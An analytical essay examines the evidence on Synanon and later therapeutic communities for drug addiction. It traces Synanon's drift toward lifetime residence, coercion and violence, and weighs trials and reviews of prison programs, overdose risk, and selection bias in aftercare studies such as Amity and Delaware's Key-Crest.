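Synanon originally intended to send people back to ordinary life. David Deitch, a member from 1961 to 1964, describes three stages on the Distillations podcast. A resident first lived and worked at Synanon, then lived there but worked outside, and finally lived and worked outside while still coming to meetings.

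When Deitch arrived, people generally lived at Synanon for no more than six months. Around 1962, Dederich set a minimum stay of one year. Deitch says Dederich did this because people were relapsing, which threatened Synanon's reputation as "the miracle on the beach." By early 1964, according to Deitch, Dederich had decided to drop the second and third stages. Deitch, who was running a Synanon house in Connecticut, kept graduating residents he thought were ready, so Synanon expelled him.

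Synanon made the change over several years. The later stages still existed when Stallone arrived in 1965. *Synanon Church*, a profile of the group's history and beliefs, dates the decisive break to late 1968 and early 1969, when Synanon stopped preparing people to leave and began to expect former addicts to stay for life. Around the same time, it began admitting "squares," people without a drug problem who liked the way of life and often paid to share it.

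Making treatment longer was a reasonable response to relapse. Dederich could have tested it by comparing people who left after six months with people who left after a year or two. Instead, he stopped graduating people, so Synanon no longer produced graduates whose relapses could embarrass it.

Synanon also chose a measure of success that ignored relapse after people left. In a 1973 promotional film, it counted "clean man days," each a day that one person lived at Synanon and did honest work without drugs or alcohol. A man who stayed for a year and went back to heroin the following week would still have added 365 days to the total. Synanon explained in the film that it had no way to track people after they left.

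### Counting the people who left

Synanon claimed recovery rates of 80 to 100 percent, according to Gizmodo, but no outside source ever confirmed them. By contrast, in Synanon's own survey of people it admitted during one four-month period, half had left within a month, and only a third were still there after six months.

A visitor would hardly have guessed this, because 61 percent of the people living at Synanon in 1972 had been there for more than a year. Both figures can be right, because someone who stays for five years is far more likely to be there when a visitor comes than someone who leaves after two weeks. Maillet talked with more than a hundred current residents and concluded that Synanon helped many people to abandon drugs and crime. That was a fair description of the people he met. He wrote that some of the thousands who had left might have benefited too, but that there was "no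 reasonable way to know."

It is also somewhat uncertain whether residents abstained while inside Synanon. Maillet thought it highly unlikely that Synanon would allow urine tests on any soldiers the Army sent. The main evidence that residents were clean is therefore that they lived close together and were strongly encouraged to report one another. This is fairly good evidence, since regular heroin use would have been hard to hide, but residents probably missed some occasional use.

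The sociologist Richard Ofshe found that of the 6,000 to 10,000 people who lived at Synanon between 1958 and 1968, only 65, or about 1 percent, had been rehabilitated and gone on to live and work independently. His standard was much stricter than staying off drugs, and a man who walked out after eight months and never used heroin again would probably not be among the 65. The total may also include many people who stayed only a few days.

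In an interview that Brecher quotes, Dederich said that between 10,000 and 12,000 people had gone through Synanon and that only "a small handful" of those who left had become ex-addicts. He added, "Roughly one in ten has stayed clean outside for as much as two years."

Brecher takes this to mean that about 90 percent of Synanon's graduates relapsed, but Dederich did not say which group he was taking one in ten of. One in ten of everyone who had gone through Synanon would be at least 1,000 people, which is more than "a handful" suggests. One in ten of Ofshe's 65 would be six or seven. It is also unclear what Dederich meant by two years, since he may have meant that this was the longest anyone in the group had stayed off drugs.

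Dederich was also guessing, and by 1971 he had a reason to guess low. A high success rate had helped make Synanon famous when it promised to cure addicts, but it now wanted them to stay for life, which made a high relapse rate more useful. In the same interview, he called the idea of graduates "a sop to social workers and professionals" and said that an addict would have to live at Synanon "all his life." Maillet also noticed that residents had a reason to stay because they believed that people who left went back to drugs.

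Even if the success rate of one in ten is accurate, judging Synanon's effect requires a comparison group. The closest available comes from a study Brecher describes, in which the psychiatrist George Vaillant followed 100 former patients of the federal prison hospital at Lexington. All but ten became addicted again within two years. By this very rough comparison, people who left Synanon did about as well as people who left Lexington.

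But the two groups differed, and so did the measures. Three of Vaillant's ten had never used narcotics more than once a day, and three died within four years of leaving, so his figure makes Lexington look better than it was. People who went to Synanon may have been unusually determined, as Brecher believed, because they had to be willing to quit cold turkey and put up with harsh treatment. But Maillet thought they were not a highly selected group, and some had come to avoid jail. With figures this rough, it would be hard to tell a program that doubled people's chances of staying off drugs from one that did nothing.

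Brecher is more certain, and concludes that Synanon and its imitators failed because heroin is so addictive. In his view, life in a therapeutic community controlled anxiety, depression and craving but did not cure them, so they often came back when people left. He may be right, but he also points out that nobody had published a study of people who completed a therapeutic community and moved away. Deitch's and Dederich's statements make it likely that most people relapsed, but they don't provide a reliable rate.

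### Graduates on the payroll

*The Phenomenon of Self-perpetuation in Synanon-Type Drug Treatment Programs* (1973) reviewed the few data that seemed reliable on Synanon and the programs that copied it. Dropout rates were high, and half or more of the people who completed a program stayed on as staff. The paper suggests that staying on as staff may account for whatever success the programs had.

A staff job keeps a former addict among people who don't use drugs and who would soon notice if he did. He also loses his living if he relapses. An invented program shows how much this can affect a success rate:

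| What happened to 100 entrants | People | Off heroin two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped out | 80 | Unknown |
| Finished and joined the staff | 10 | 9 |
| Finished and moved away | 10 | 2 |

The program could truthfully say that 11 of the 20 people who finished, or 55 percent, were off heroin. Among those who finished and returned to ordinary life, 20 percent were. Brecher says that therapeutic communities did claim success rates of 50 or 60 percent, but almost entirely for people who were still members.

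Still, a staff job can be part of a real recovery. Stallone, who used to rob drugstores for drugs, says he never used heroin again after he joined Synanon, even after he left in 1972. He went on working as a drug counselor for decades, though, which kept him close to other people in recovery.

Staff jobs can't solve the problem for most residents, however, because a program needs far fewer counselors than it has residents. Programs could hire every graduate only if they kept growing. Most graduates would eventually need to stay off drugs in other jobs, among people unfamiliar with the Game.

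### Yablonsky's defense

The criminologist Lewis Yablonsky thought that using former addicts as therapists was Synanon's great contribution. In *Whatever Happened to Synanon?*, Yablonsky (2002) argues that they know an addict's excuses because they once made the same ones, are hard to fool, and have gone through the change they ask of others. He credits Synanon with a method that hundreds of programs around the world adopted, including Daytop and Phoenix House in New York, and believes that tens of thousands of people gave up drugs as a result.

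Yablonsky spent part of almost every day at Synanon from 1961 to 1966, served as its research director and sat on its board. He also married a Synanon graduate. He had good access but also strong reasons to think well of the place.

His main figure is that about 65 percent of people released from therapeutic communities go at least three years without being arrested again. His only source is "preliminary research data," and the figure covers therapeutic communities in general rather than Synanon. It also measures arrests, and a person can use heroin for years without being arrested.

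Yablonsky is more convincing about what happened inside Synanon. Former addicts did keep other addicts off drugs while they lived together, and Maillet, who had none of Yablonsky's ties to Synanon, saw the same thing. The method's worldwide spread shows that many people believed in it, including former members, but it spread before anyone had good evidence about what happened to residents after they left.

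Yablonsky blames the later scandals on the utopian commune that Synanon became after 1968, not on the treatment program he had known. He argues that the telephone would be no less useful if Alexander Bell had behaved bizarrely in his later years. That is true of the telephone, which anyone can test by making a call, but Synanon's treatment never had a comparable test. Dederich also used one of the treatment's main tools, the Game, in the abuses that followed.

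### Coercion and collapse

In the summer of 1973, Dederich poured a can of root beer over the head of a woman who kept interrupting him during a Game. According to Pendle, this shocked members because Dederich had broken the rule against violence, but his more devoted followers took it as a sign that the rule had changed. Juvenile courts soon began sending troubled children to Synanon, and members brutally beat the ones who rebelled.

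In 1977 Dederich decided that Synanon should have no more babies. He demanded that men have vasectomies, and Synanon ordered pregnant women to have abortions. Some men agreed at once, and others gave in after fellow members pressured them in the Game. Later that year, Dederich told couples to separate and choose new partners for three years at a time.

The group pressure that made Synanon residents give up heroin and cigarettes could also make them give up having children. Their abstinence may therefore have been only compliance with the people around them, like an inmate's good conduct in a boot camp.

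Synanon declared itself a religion in 1974, partly for the tax advantage. It bought more than $300,000 worth of guns and ammunition and trained a security force called the Imperial Marines. In October 1978, members put a rattlesnake in the mailbox of Paul Morantz, a lawyer who had won a $300,000 judgment against Synanon. The snake bit him and nearly killed him. Dederich and two members pleaded no contest to the charges that followed, and Dederich had to give up control of the organization. Synanon later lost its tax exemption, went bankrupt and dissolved in 1991.

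By the time of the attack, Dederich was drinking again after about twenty years sober, though he had never left Synanon. Stallone, who had left years earlier, heard from friends that the drinking began after Dederich's wife died in 1977 and that the people around him tried to hide it. Police who tracked him down in Arizona found him in a stupor with an empty whiskey bottle in front of him. Nobody was supposed to be exempt from the Game, but Deitch says that by then Dederich had nobody to answer to. His relapse is only one case, but it suggests that even inside Synanon, sobriety could depend on other people being able to enforce it.

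## Do later therapeutic communities change what residents do after leaving?

Prisoners who go through a therapeutic community return to crime somewhat less often than similar prisoners who get little or no treatment. It is much less clear that a community works better than a cheaper program. A large Pennsylvania trial randomly assigned men to a therapeutic community or to ordinary counseling, and the community's residents did no better. In therapeutic communities outside prison, graduates often keep their gains, but most residents leave long before graduation.

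### From Synanon to Phoenix House

The programs that copied Synanon kept its communal life, hierarchy and confrontations. Synanon's Game became the encounter group, which Kooyman (1992), in *The therapeutic community for addicts*, calls a main element of treatment in most of these programs. Professionals added techniques from psychoanalysis and humanistic psychology. Between 1968 and 1989, the approach spread across Europe through Phoenix House in London and Emiliehoeve in the Netherlands (Broekaert, Vandevelde et al., 2006).

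Synanon's successors gave up the idea that residents should stay for life. Their programs ended with a re-entry stage and graduation, so researchers could follow graduates as well as dropouts.

By 1972 Phoenix House was the largest therapeutic community for former heroin addicts in the United States. In *Phoenix House*, De Leon, Holland and Rosenthal (1972) compared the arrests of 254 dropouts in the year before they entered and the year after they left. Even these dropouts had fewer arrests after leaving, and arrests fell more among those who had stayed longer. De Leon and colleagues thought the results fitted the theory that Phoenix House had socialized addicts out of crime.

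But the study had no comparison group of untreated addicts, and arrests would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, since addicts may enter treatment because of an arrest.

### Graduates and dropouts in Melbourne

Toumbourou, Hamilton and colleagues (1994), in *Out of Harms Reach*, more carefully followed up former residents of Odyssey House, a therapeutic community in Melbourne, Australia. They started with the 1,116 people whose main stay fell between 1984 and 1988. Most were heroin users in their twenties, and 85 percent already had convictions. The researchers sorted them into seven groups by the highest level they had reached, from people who never got past induction to graduates, and randomly sampled 427, with roughly equal numbers from each group. They interviewed 255 and confirmed that 20 had died. They also checked conviction, prison and methadone records, including those of people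 they couldn't interview.

The researchers used people who had left during induction or pre-treatment as the comparison group, because those people had received very little of the program. Graduates improved more than this group and mostly kept their gains in the following years.

Residents who reached the upper levels but left before graduating used less heroin and spent less time in prison during the program and soon after leaving. Many then relapsed, with a median time to relapse of about six months for those at the third and fourth levels. Former residents mostly blamed isolation and peer pressure. By the time of the interviews, they differed little from the comparison group on several measures.

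The comparison group, people who had left Odyssey House almost immediately, had been catching up. They gradually used fewer drugs and committed fewer crimes, partly because they entered other treatment, especially methadone programs.

Something about finishing the program, such as the re-entry stage, may have protected the graduates, or they may have been people who would have recovered anywhere. Toumbourou and colleagues lean toward the first explanation. Intelligence and previous treatment helped predict who would reach the higher levels but did little to predict how people fared afterwards, so those two factors don't explain the graduates' success. Determination might explain it, but the researchers had no good way to measure it.

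Odyssey House's board asked for the study, and one of the authors worked there, but the researchers were probably not trying to please their sponsor. They found that reductions in drug use and crime were at the lower end of those in published studies of therapeutic communities and methadone treatment, and that most people who entered left too early to benefit.

### Do longer stays cause better results?

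Studies repeatedly find that longer stays are associated with better results. *Therapeutic communities for addictions*, a systematic review, reports that length of stay and aftercare consistently predict recovery. Supporters see the link between longer stays and better results as a reason to consider these programs the gold standard for people with the most severe problems, according to *Context, mechanisms and outcomes of a social enterprise model of residential rehabilitation* (2026).

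Part of the link between longer stays and better outcomes is probably selection bias, since steadier people tend to stay longer. Relapse can also cut a stay short, because a resident who starts using drugs again may walk out, or staff may expel him. In the data, his short stay then looks like the cause of his relapse rather than the result.

Interviewing people a fixed time after they leave can also make longer stays look more effective than they are. Suppose two people enter on the same day, one leaves after a month and the other after 18 months, and researchers interview each of them a year after leaving. The first interview is 13 months after entry and the second is 30. If addicts improve as the years pass, the person who stayed longer will look better simply because he has had 17 more months to improve.

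Most earlier studies of therapeutic communities had measured outcomes only from the day people left. Toumbourou and colleagues also compared people at the same length of time after entry. Graduates still did better, but residents who had reached the higher levels without graduating differed little from the comparison group. The level a resident reached also seemed to predict results better than the number of days spent there. If time in the program were what mattered, days should have been the better predictor.

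The Cochrane review *Therapeutic communities for substance related disorder* (Smith, Gates and Foxcroft, 2006) includes a few trials that randomly assigned people to programs of different lengths. People assigned to a standard therapeutic community were more likely to have jobs afterwards than those assigned to a shorter, enhanced version. Because the assignment was random, this is some evidence that the longer program itself helps, at least with employment.

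The other trials of program length that Smith and colleagues describe mainly show who stayed in treatment. As expected, more people completed a three-month program than a six-month one, because they had half as long to drop out. In another trial, more people were still in treatment after 40 days if their program was planned to last 12 months instead of six. Neither result shows what happened after people left.

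### What the reviews found

Smith and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of therapeutic communities and found only seven, which differed too much for their results to be averaged. They saw little evidence that therapeutic communities did better than other residential treatment. In one trial, people who lived in the community were less likely to leave in the first two weeks than people who attended a day version, but they were less likely to be abstinent at six months.

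The two prison trials in the review had more favorable results. In one, which compared a therapeutic community with no treatment, residents were 32 percent less likely to be back in prison 12 months after release. According to Drug and Alcohol Findings, this was the Amity program in California, and the gap had narrowed by five years, when 76 percent of residents and 83 percent of the untreated group had returned to prison.

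In the second prison trial, the therapeutic community cut returns to prison by 72 percent compared with a mental health program, a suspiciously large effect. A later review lists what appears to be the same trial, with 236 people assigned to the two groups but only 107 followed up. With more than half the participants missing, it is hard to know whether the program worked that well or whether including them would have shrunk the effect.

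*The Effectiveness of Incarceration-Based Drug Treatment on Criminal Behavior* (Mitchell, Wilson and MacKenzie, 2012), a Campbell review, covered 74 evaluations of drug treatment in prisons and jails, including studies without random assignment. Therapeutic communities had the most consistent results, with modest reductions in both reoffending and drug use. Boot camps for drug offenders had almost no effect on either. *Incarceration-based therapeutic communities for adults*, an entry in the US Department of Justice's CrimeSolutions database, reports an average odds ratio of 1.38 in the programs' favor across the review's 30 studies of therapeutic communities for adults. At that ratio, if half of the comparison group reoffended, about 42 percent of the residents would.

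A reduction of eight people in a hundred is larger than the average effect of boot camps. But Drug and Alcohol Findings notes that only two of the studies in the review randomly assigned people to a therapeutic community, and warns that the favorable average could be the result of accumulated bias.

In a study of the Stay 'n Out prison program, police rearrested 27 percent of the men from the therapeutic community while they were on parole, compared with 41 percent of men who had been on its waiting list. But the men from the waiting list were on parole for over six months longer, so they had more time to be arrested, which biased the comparison in the program's favor. The two groups were equally likely to complete parole successfully.

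In *The Effects of Therapeutic Community on Recidivism*, Jensen and Kane (2012) followed 725 men who left four Idaho prisons in 2004. Prison staff chose who entered the therapeutic communities, which removed one source of bias because the men couldn't volunteer. But the main comparison was between men who completed the program and men who needed it but didn't take part. Jensen and Kane put the dropouts in a separate group, so the completers were all men who had managed to finish, while the comparison group could include men who would have dropped out.

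Jensen and Kane also divided the men into three groups by how likely staff were to judge that they needed the program. In the middle group, 38 percent of the completers were rearrested within about four years, compared with 67 percent of the men who needed the program but didn't take part. Among those most likely to need it, the figures were 59 and 66 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Completing the program had no significant effect on reconviction. Jensen and Kane think sentencing policy and charging practices explain why fewer arrests didn't lead to significantly fewer convictions. A program that helped only some of the men a little would also produce results like these.

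*Effectiveness of psychological interventions in prison to reduce recidivism* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2021) avoided most of these problems by including only randomized trials. It covered 29 trials of psychological treatment in prison, with 9,443 participants. Overall, treatment seemed to reduce reoffending. But small trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published, and when the reviewers removed trials with fewer than 50 people in the treatment group, the reduction shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

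Therapeutic communities were the only type of treatment that still showed a significant benefit. Beaudry and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.64, which becomes 1.56 when inverted to match the Campbell review. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.10 to 2.17, so the true benefit could be anywhere from small to very large.

This result comes from only two trials, Amity and a program for women called Challenge to Change. Both offered residents voluntary help after release, and 83 percent of Challenge to Change participants accepted it. The reviewers rated two of their 29 trials as having a low risk of bias, and neither tested a therapeutic community.

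Recent reviews of prison programs are also favorable. Favril, Strang and Fazel (2025), in *Drug use among people in prison*, call the evidence that therapeutic communities reduce recidivism "compelling," and say they reduce drug use to a lesser extent. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Macdonald and colleagues, whose estimates are close to the earlier ones:

| Review | Outcome | Odds ratio (above 1 favors the community) | Residents reoffending, if 50% of the comparison group does |
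|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Reoffending | 1.38 | 42% |
| Beaudry and colleagues | Return to prison | 1.56 | 39% |
| Macdonald and colleagues | Rearrest, 6 to 12 months | 1.39 | 42% |
| Macdonald and colleagues | Return to prison, 24 months | 1.47 | 40% |

The agreement between the reviews adds only limited confidence. Macdonald and colleagues' figures come from cohort studies, which do not assign people to groups at random, so they can have the same weaknesses as the Campbell review. Reviews of the same field also tend to reuse the same studies.

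Reviews of programs outside prison disagree more. *A systematic review of studies examining effectiveness of therapeutic communities* (Magor-Blatch, Bhullar and colleagues, 2014) concludes that treatment generally reduces drug use and crime. *Effectiveness of therapeutic communities* (Malivert and colleagues) found that people used fewer drugs after treatment but that lasting benefits were uncertain. The 2026 paper on residential rehabilitation calls the evidence "contested" and cites a review in which 9 to 56 percent of residents completed their programs and 21 to 100 percent had relapsed by follow-up. These ranges are so wide that an average would be a poor guide to any particular program.

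### The Pennsylvania trial

Welsh had studied therapeutic communities in Pennsylvania before he and his colleagues ran the randomized trial at Chester. In a 2007 study that was respectable by the standards of the field, he compared 217 men from therapeutic communities in five prisons with 491 who were eligible but hadn't taken part because there wasn't enough space. Jensen and Kane report that the men who completed the program had significantly fewer rearrests and returns to prison over the next two years.

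The trial at Chester had a different result. The prison took only men with severe drug problems, between 18 and 34 months left to serve and no serious mental illness. Evaluators had confirmed beforehand that its therapeutic community followed the standard model satisfactorily, so poor delivery probably doesn't explain the result. Both the community and the outpatient counseling lasted 12 months, and graduates of both had to complete six months of aftercare. They differed greatly in the amount of treatment, with 1,300 hours in the community and 150 in counseling.

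Of the 604 men in the analysis, the lottery had assigned 286 to the therapeutic community and 318 to counseling. Within three years of release, 44 percent of the men assigned to the community went back to prison, compared with 38 percent of those assigned to counseling. Only 13 percent of the men did not complete their treatment, and the share was about the same in both programs, so dropouts don't explain the gap.

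The difference of six people in a hundred was not statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers adjusted for other factors, including each man's risk of reoffending and whether he had finished treatment. That adjustment is somewhat suspect because men finished treatment after the lottery, and the program may have influenced whether they did. In the researchers' final analysis, which also allowed the programs' effects to vary by type of man, the community was no more effective than counseling.

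The 95 percent interval from the unadjusted figures runs from about two fewer men in a hundred returning to prison after the community at Chester than after counseling to about 14 more. So the community might have had a tiny advantage over counseling, but probably not one as large as the roughly eight people in a hundred that the Campbell review found in comparisons with little or no treatment.

Beaudry and colleagues' review does not include this trial. In a rough calculation, adding it to their two trials lowers the average odds ratio from 1.56 to about 1.09, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.37. The three trials used different comparison groups, so the new average isn't a good estimate of any particular effect, but the drop shows how much the favorable result depends on which trials are included.

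### High-risk and angry men

At Chester, men at low and medium risk of reoffending did about equally well in both programs, but the men at highest risk did worse in the therapeutic community than in the other program. Welsh and colleagues had expected the highest-risk men to benefit most from the therapeutic community. Many prison systems reserve their most intensive programs for the people most likely to reoffend, on the theory that they have the most to gain.

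Hostile or angry men also went back to prison more often, or sooner, if they had been in the therapeutic community rather than in counseling. The calmest quarter of the men did better in the therapeutic community, and the rest did better in counseling.

Welsh and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that intensive contact and confrontation may not suit every high-risk prisoner. A man who is quick to anger may learn little from months of other prisoners criticizing him, and might learn more from a counselor he sees a few hours a week. Housing high-risk men together for a year could also do harm if they influence one another more than the program influences them.

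The finding about anger is harder to use than the finding about risk, because staff assessed risk at the start but measured anger in the last month of treatment. The calm men may have been calm when they arrived, in which case prisons could use anger to decide where to send people. Or the community may have suited some men and made them calmer. Nobody measured their anger at the start, so the trial can't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't seem to have tested whether men with the most severe drug problems did better in the community, though they are the group the community's defenders would most want to know about.

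### Better than nothing, or better than counseling?

The reviews and the Pennsylvania trial can both be right. Suppose that 50 of every 100 prisoners would return to prison without treatment, and that either a therapeutic community or outpatient counseling would reduce this to 42. Researchers would find eight fewer returns per 100 prisoners if they compared the community with no treatment, but no difference if they compared it with counseling.

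The Campbell review provides some support for this explanation. Most of its comparison groups got little or no treatment, and group counseling also reduced reoffending on average, though it did not reduce drug use. *A Systematic Review of Reviews of Correctional Mental Health Services* also reports several comparisons that found no difference between therapeutic communities and other active treatments, although that evidence was of very low quality.

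Chester may also have been an unusually good place to get counseling, since the men lived among others who were trying to quit. Outpatient programs leave more of the day free for work and education, which may help after release. Both groups also had to complete aftercare, and any benefit from it would have made their results more alike.

The main evidence against this explanation is the Challenge to Change trial, which contributed to the favorable average in Beaudry and colleagues' review even though its comparison group took a cognitive behavioral course for drug problems. But cognitive behavioral programs had no effect on reoffending in that review, so the course may have been a weak comparison. The trial also had no untreated group, so it is possible that neither program at Chester did any good.

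If the two programs work equally well, cost should decide between them. Welsh and colleagues cite estimates that residential treatment costs nearly three times as much as outpatient treatment, but much of that cost is food and lodging, which a prison provides anyway. Drug and Alcohol Findings cites an estimate that treatment in a therapeutic community adds $1,536 to the cost of imprisonment, compared with $21,251 for treatment in a therapeutic community outside prison. The case for counseling is therefore stronger outside prison, although the trial that supports it took place in a prison.

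### Overdose

Unless researchers check death records, a recidivism study can count a man who dies of an overdose in his first week home as a success, because he is never arrested again, or omit him entirely. Jensen and Kane's Idaho sample excluded men who had died.

Drug overdose is the leading cause of death after release from prison. Favril and colleagues cite a study of more than 30,000 people released from prisons in Washington State. In the first two weeks, their risk of dying from an overdose was over 100 times that of the general population. One likely reason is that people lose their tolerance when they stop using opioids or use less, so a dose they took every day before prison can kill them after release. Some people also take more risks after release or mix several drugs, and some overdose on purpose.

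Someone who spends a year drug-free in a residential program loses tolerance to heroin, just as a prisoner does, and should face the same risk of overdose if he goes back to his old dose. The better the program is at keeping him off heroin, the more tolerance he will have lost. The people who left Odyssey House's upper levels typically relapsed about six months later, long after their tolerance would have fallen.

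There is less evidence on deaths after residential treatment than on deaths after prison. Toumbourou and colleagues found that 8 to 9 percent of people who left Odyssey House during induction or pre-treatment had died by follow-up, compared with 2 to 5 percent of those who reached higher levels. This pattern does not suggest that longer stays raise the risk of death, but there were only 20 deaths in total and the difference was not statistically significant. The figures also cover several years, so they can't show whether the first weeks at home were especially dangerous. According to the 2026 paper on residential rehabilitation, reviews have found no evidence that such treatment reduces deaths.

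Methadone and buprenorphine, which replace heroin with a steady dose of a safer opioid, have nearly the opposite record to therapeutic communities. Favril and colleagues report that this treatment cuts deaths from all causes by about three-quarters in the first four weeks after people with opioid addiction leave prison. It has no clear effect on recidivism. A prison system that judged its programs only by rearrests would therefore rank a therapeutic community above a treatment that prevents many deaths soon after release.

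## Does aftercare make change last, or does it select people who would have done well anyway?

Aftercare probably reduces reoffending, but by much less than its best-known results suggest. Those results compare people who finished aftercare with people who didn't, and people who finish tend to have better prospects already. Better evidence comes from places where a lottery, a shortage of beds or a change in the rules decided who got aftercare. That evidence is mostly favorable, though the benefit may not last long after aftercare ends.

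### Amity over five years

The most quoted figures come from Amity, the therapeutic community in a medium-security prison in San Diego. It housed 200 men with drug problems for the last 9 to 12 months of their sentences. Men who finished could choose to spend up to a year at Vista, a 40-place aftercare house outside the prison, where they continued the same curriculum.

*Amity Prison TC Evaluation* (Wexler, Deleon and colleagues, 1999) describes how researchers drew names at random from Amity's waiting list as beds came free. Of 715 volunteers, 425 got a place. The other 290 reached their release dates without one and became the control group. In prison they had only limited drug education and 12-step groups.

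The table shows how many men went back to prison, for a new arrest or a parole violation. The 12-month rates come from a critical review in *TRIAD Drug Treatment Evaluation Project Six-Month Interim Report* by Federal Bureau of Prisons researchers Pelissier, Gaes and colleagues (1998). The other rates come from CrimeSolutions. The 36-month rate for Amity is an estimate from its subgroup results.

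| Time since release | Men in the analysis | Assigned to Amity | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 715 | 33.9% | 49.7% |
| 24 months | 263 | 43.3% | 67.1% |
| 36 months | 478 | about 69% | 75.0% |
| 5 years | 576 | 75.7% | 83.4% |

The gap at 24 months is impressive, but it is based only on the 263 men researchers had followed that long. At 36 months the difference was not statistically significant. At five years it was significant again, at about eight percentage points, and the two groups did not differ in hard drug use. Amity seems to have delayed men's return to prison more than it prevented it.

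The five-year report, Prendergast, Hall and colleagues' *Amity Prison-Based Therapeutic Community* (2004), analyzed how long men stayed out before their first return. When it adjusted for several factors at once, the effect of being assigned to Amity disappeared, though this result looks worse for Amity than it is. Age and treatment after release predicted how long the men stayed out.

But only men who were assigned to Amity by lottery and finished it could go on to Vista. If Amity helped mainly by getting men into aftercare, adjusting for aftercare would hide a real effect of Amity. The same result would appear if aftercare did nothing and the men who sought treatment after release were more determined. Prendergast and colleagues warn that selection bias rules out strong claims about aftercare. They say only that men in either group who got any formal treatment after release were more likely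 to stay out of prison.

### Why 27 percent is not the effect of aftercare

At 36 months, 27 percent of the men who had completed both Amity and Vista were back in prison, compared with 75 percent of the other groups (Wexler, Melnick and colleagues, 1999, *Three-Year Reincarceration Outcomes for Amity In-Prison Therapeutic Community and Aftercare in California*). Separating the groups shows why this difference should not be taken to mean that aftercare cuts reimprisonment by almost two-thirds.

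| Group | Men in the original sample | Back in prison at 24 months | At 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished Amity and Vista | 92 | 14% | 27% |
| Finished Amity, left Vista early | 45 | 60% | not analyzed |
| Finished Amity, did not enter Vista | 193 | 49% | 79% |
| Dropped out of Amity | 95 | 58% | 82% |
| Controls | 290 | 67% | 75% |

The lottery made the 425 men assigned to Amity comparable with the 290 controls, but it didn't provide a comparable group for the 92 men who finished Vista. To be among the 92, a man had to stick with the prison program, volunteer for up to another year in an institution when he could have gone home, and then finish that too. About 60 of the controls would probably have done the same if they had had the chance, but there is no way to identify them.

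At 36 months, the men who finished Amity but skipped Vista had done slightly worse than the untreated controls. The gap is small enough that chance could explain it, but selection could also produce it if the men with the best prospects went on to Vista.

A man who went back to prison in his second month at Vista also counted as a dropout, so his failure did not count against the finishers. The Amity researchers acknowledged that a man living at Vista had less opportunity to get into trouble than a man living on his own. Pelissier and colleagues suggest starting the follow-up period on the day each man left Vista. This would make the men's surroundings more alike, but they point out that it would not remove the bias from men choosing whether to enter aftercare.

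Selection can also distort estimates of whether aftercare is worth its cost. According to a cost study that CrimeSolutions summarizes, California spent about $80 on treatment for each day of imprisonment it avoided among all the men assigned to Amity. The lottery decided who was assigned, so selection doesn't bias that figure. The study estimated that avoiding an additional day through aftercare cost $51, but no lottery decided who received aftercare, so the lower cost may partly reflect which men received it.

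### How the Bureau of Prisons tried to correct for selection

Pelissier and colleagues reviewed Amity and four other prison programs often cited as proof that treatment works. They note that prisoners decide whether to volunteer, staff decide whom to accept, and the program loses people who can't or won't meet its demands. More people leave during the move back to the community, and researchers lose track of some of the rest. Treatment may therefore have been no more than "a winnowing process."

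Graduates could be a small fraction of the people a program admitted. Oregon's Cornerstone program admitted 220 inmates over two years, and 43 graduated. In an earlier study, 29 percent of its graduates returned to prison within three years, compared with 74 percent of its dropouts and 37 percent of a group of Oregon parolees with some history of drug abuse. Graduates returned much less often than dropouts, but their rate was only eight percentage points lower than the parolees'.

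In Texas, researchers compared graduates of a prison program with untreated parolees six months after release. Police had arrested 7 percent of the graduates and 16 percent of the parolees. But the graduates had spent three of those months in a halfway house, and the researchers did not track the people the program had expelled.

Some supporters reply that weeding people out is useful in itself because it identifies who is likely to succeed. Pelissier and colleagues answer that a prison system could do this more cheaply with a better risk assessment than with a year of therapy.

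They used two methods to correct for selection. The simpler one, which the evaluation researcher Howard Bloom developed, compares everyone at prisons that offer treatment, including those who refuse it, with everyone at similar prisons that don't. Any difference must come from the people who accepted, so the method divides it by their share:

effect on those who accept = (reoffending where treatment is unavailable − reoffending where it is available) ÷ share who accept

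Nobody seems to have applied this formula to aftercare at Amity, but a rough estimate is possible. About 22 percent of the men assigned to Amity finished Vista, and 27 percent of those went back to prison within 36 months. If 80 percent of the others went back, the rate for everyone assigned to Amity was about 68.5 percent, 6.5 points below the controls. (The same weighting of the 24-month results gives 44 percent, close to the actual 43.3.) Dividing 6.5 points by 0.22 gives an effect of about 30 points on the men who finished.

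On this estimate, 57 percent of the finishers would have gone back to prison without the program, rather than 75 percent. Of the 48-point gap between the finishers and the controls, about 18 points would come from selection and 30 from treatment. That would still be a large benefit, but the calculation is fragile. It assumes that Amity neither helped nor harmed anyone who didn't finish Vista, and it can't separate Vista's effect from the effect of the prison program on the same men. The 6.5-point gap is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 2 points in the controls' favor to 15 in Amity's, so the effect on finishers could be anything from slight harm to a benefit of more than 48 points.

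The Bureau's other method, named after the economist James Heckman, jointly models who enters treatment and how long people go after release before an arrest or drug use. Suppose a prisoner volunteers even though his record makes him unlikely to. Something the researchers didn't measure, such as determination or a wish to please a judge, must have led him to do it. If people like him do better or worse after release than their records and treatment would predict, the model attributes the difference to selection and removes it from the estimated effect of treatment.

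Pelissier, Wallace and colleagues, in *Federal Prison Residential Drug Treatment Reduces Substance Use and Arrests After Release*, applied this method to 760 people who entered treatment at 20 federal prisons and 809 who did not. People who completed treatment were less likely to be arrested or use drugs in the first six months after release. Without the correction for selection, the effect would probably have looked smaller, because the programs seem to have attracted people with worse prospects than the comparison group. This may be because nonviolent offenders could earn up to a year off their sentences by finishing.

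Selection can make a program look worse as well as better, so critics can't assume that correcting for it would shrink every favorable result. But the Bureau was evaluating its own programs, the follow-up lasted only six months, and Pelissier and colleagues concede that such corrections depend on many assumptions. Graduates who went to a halfway house also had to attend counseling there, about two hours a week on average, so the study tests prison treatment and aftercare together.

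### Delaware's halfway step

Delaware's program better separated the effect of aftercare from the effect of selection. Key was a therapeutic community inside a prison. Crest was a six-month therapeutic community in a work-release center, where residents spent the first three months in treatment and then took jobs outside while still living there. Some prisoners went through both, and others only one.

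At 18 months, 77 percent of those who had been through both Key and Crest said they had not been arrested, compared with 57 percent of those who had been only through Crest, 46 percent of a comparison group in ordinary work release, and 43 percent of those who had been only through Key. The Key-only group did no better than the comparison group even though the researchers had followed only Key's graduates and left out its dropouts. The Key-only group had just 43 people, but its result suggests that the step between prison and home mattered more than the treatment in prison.

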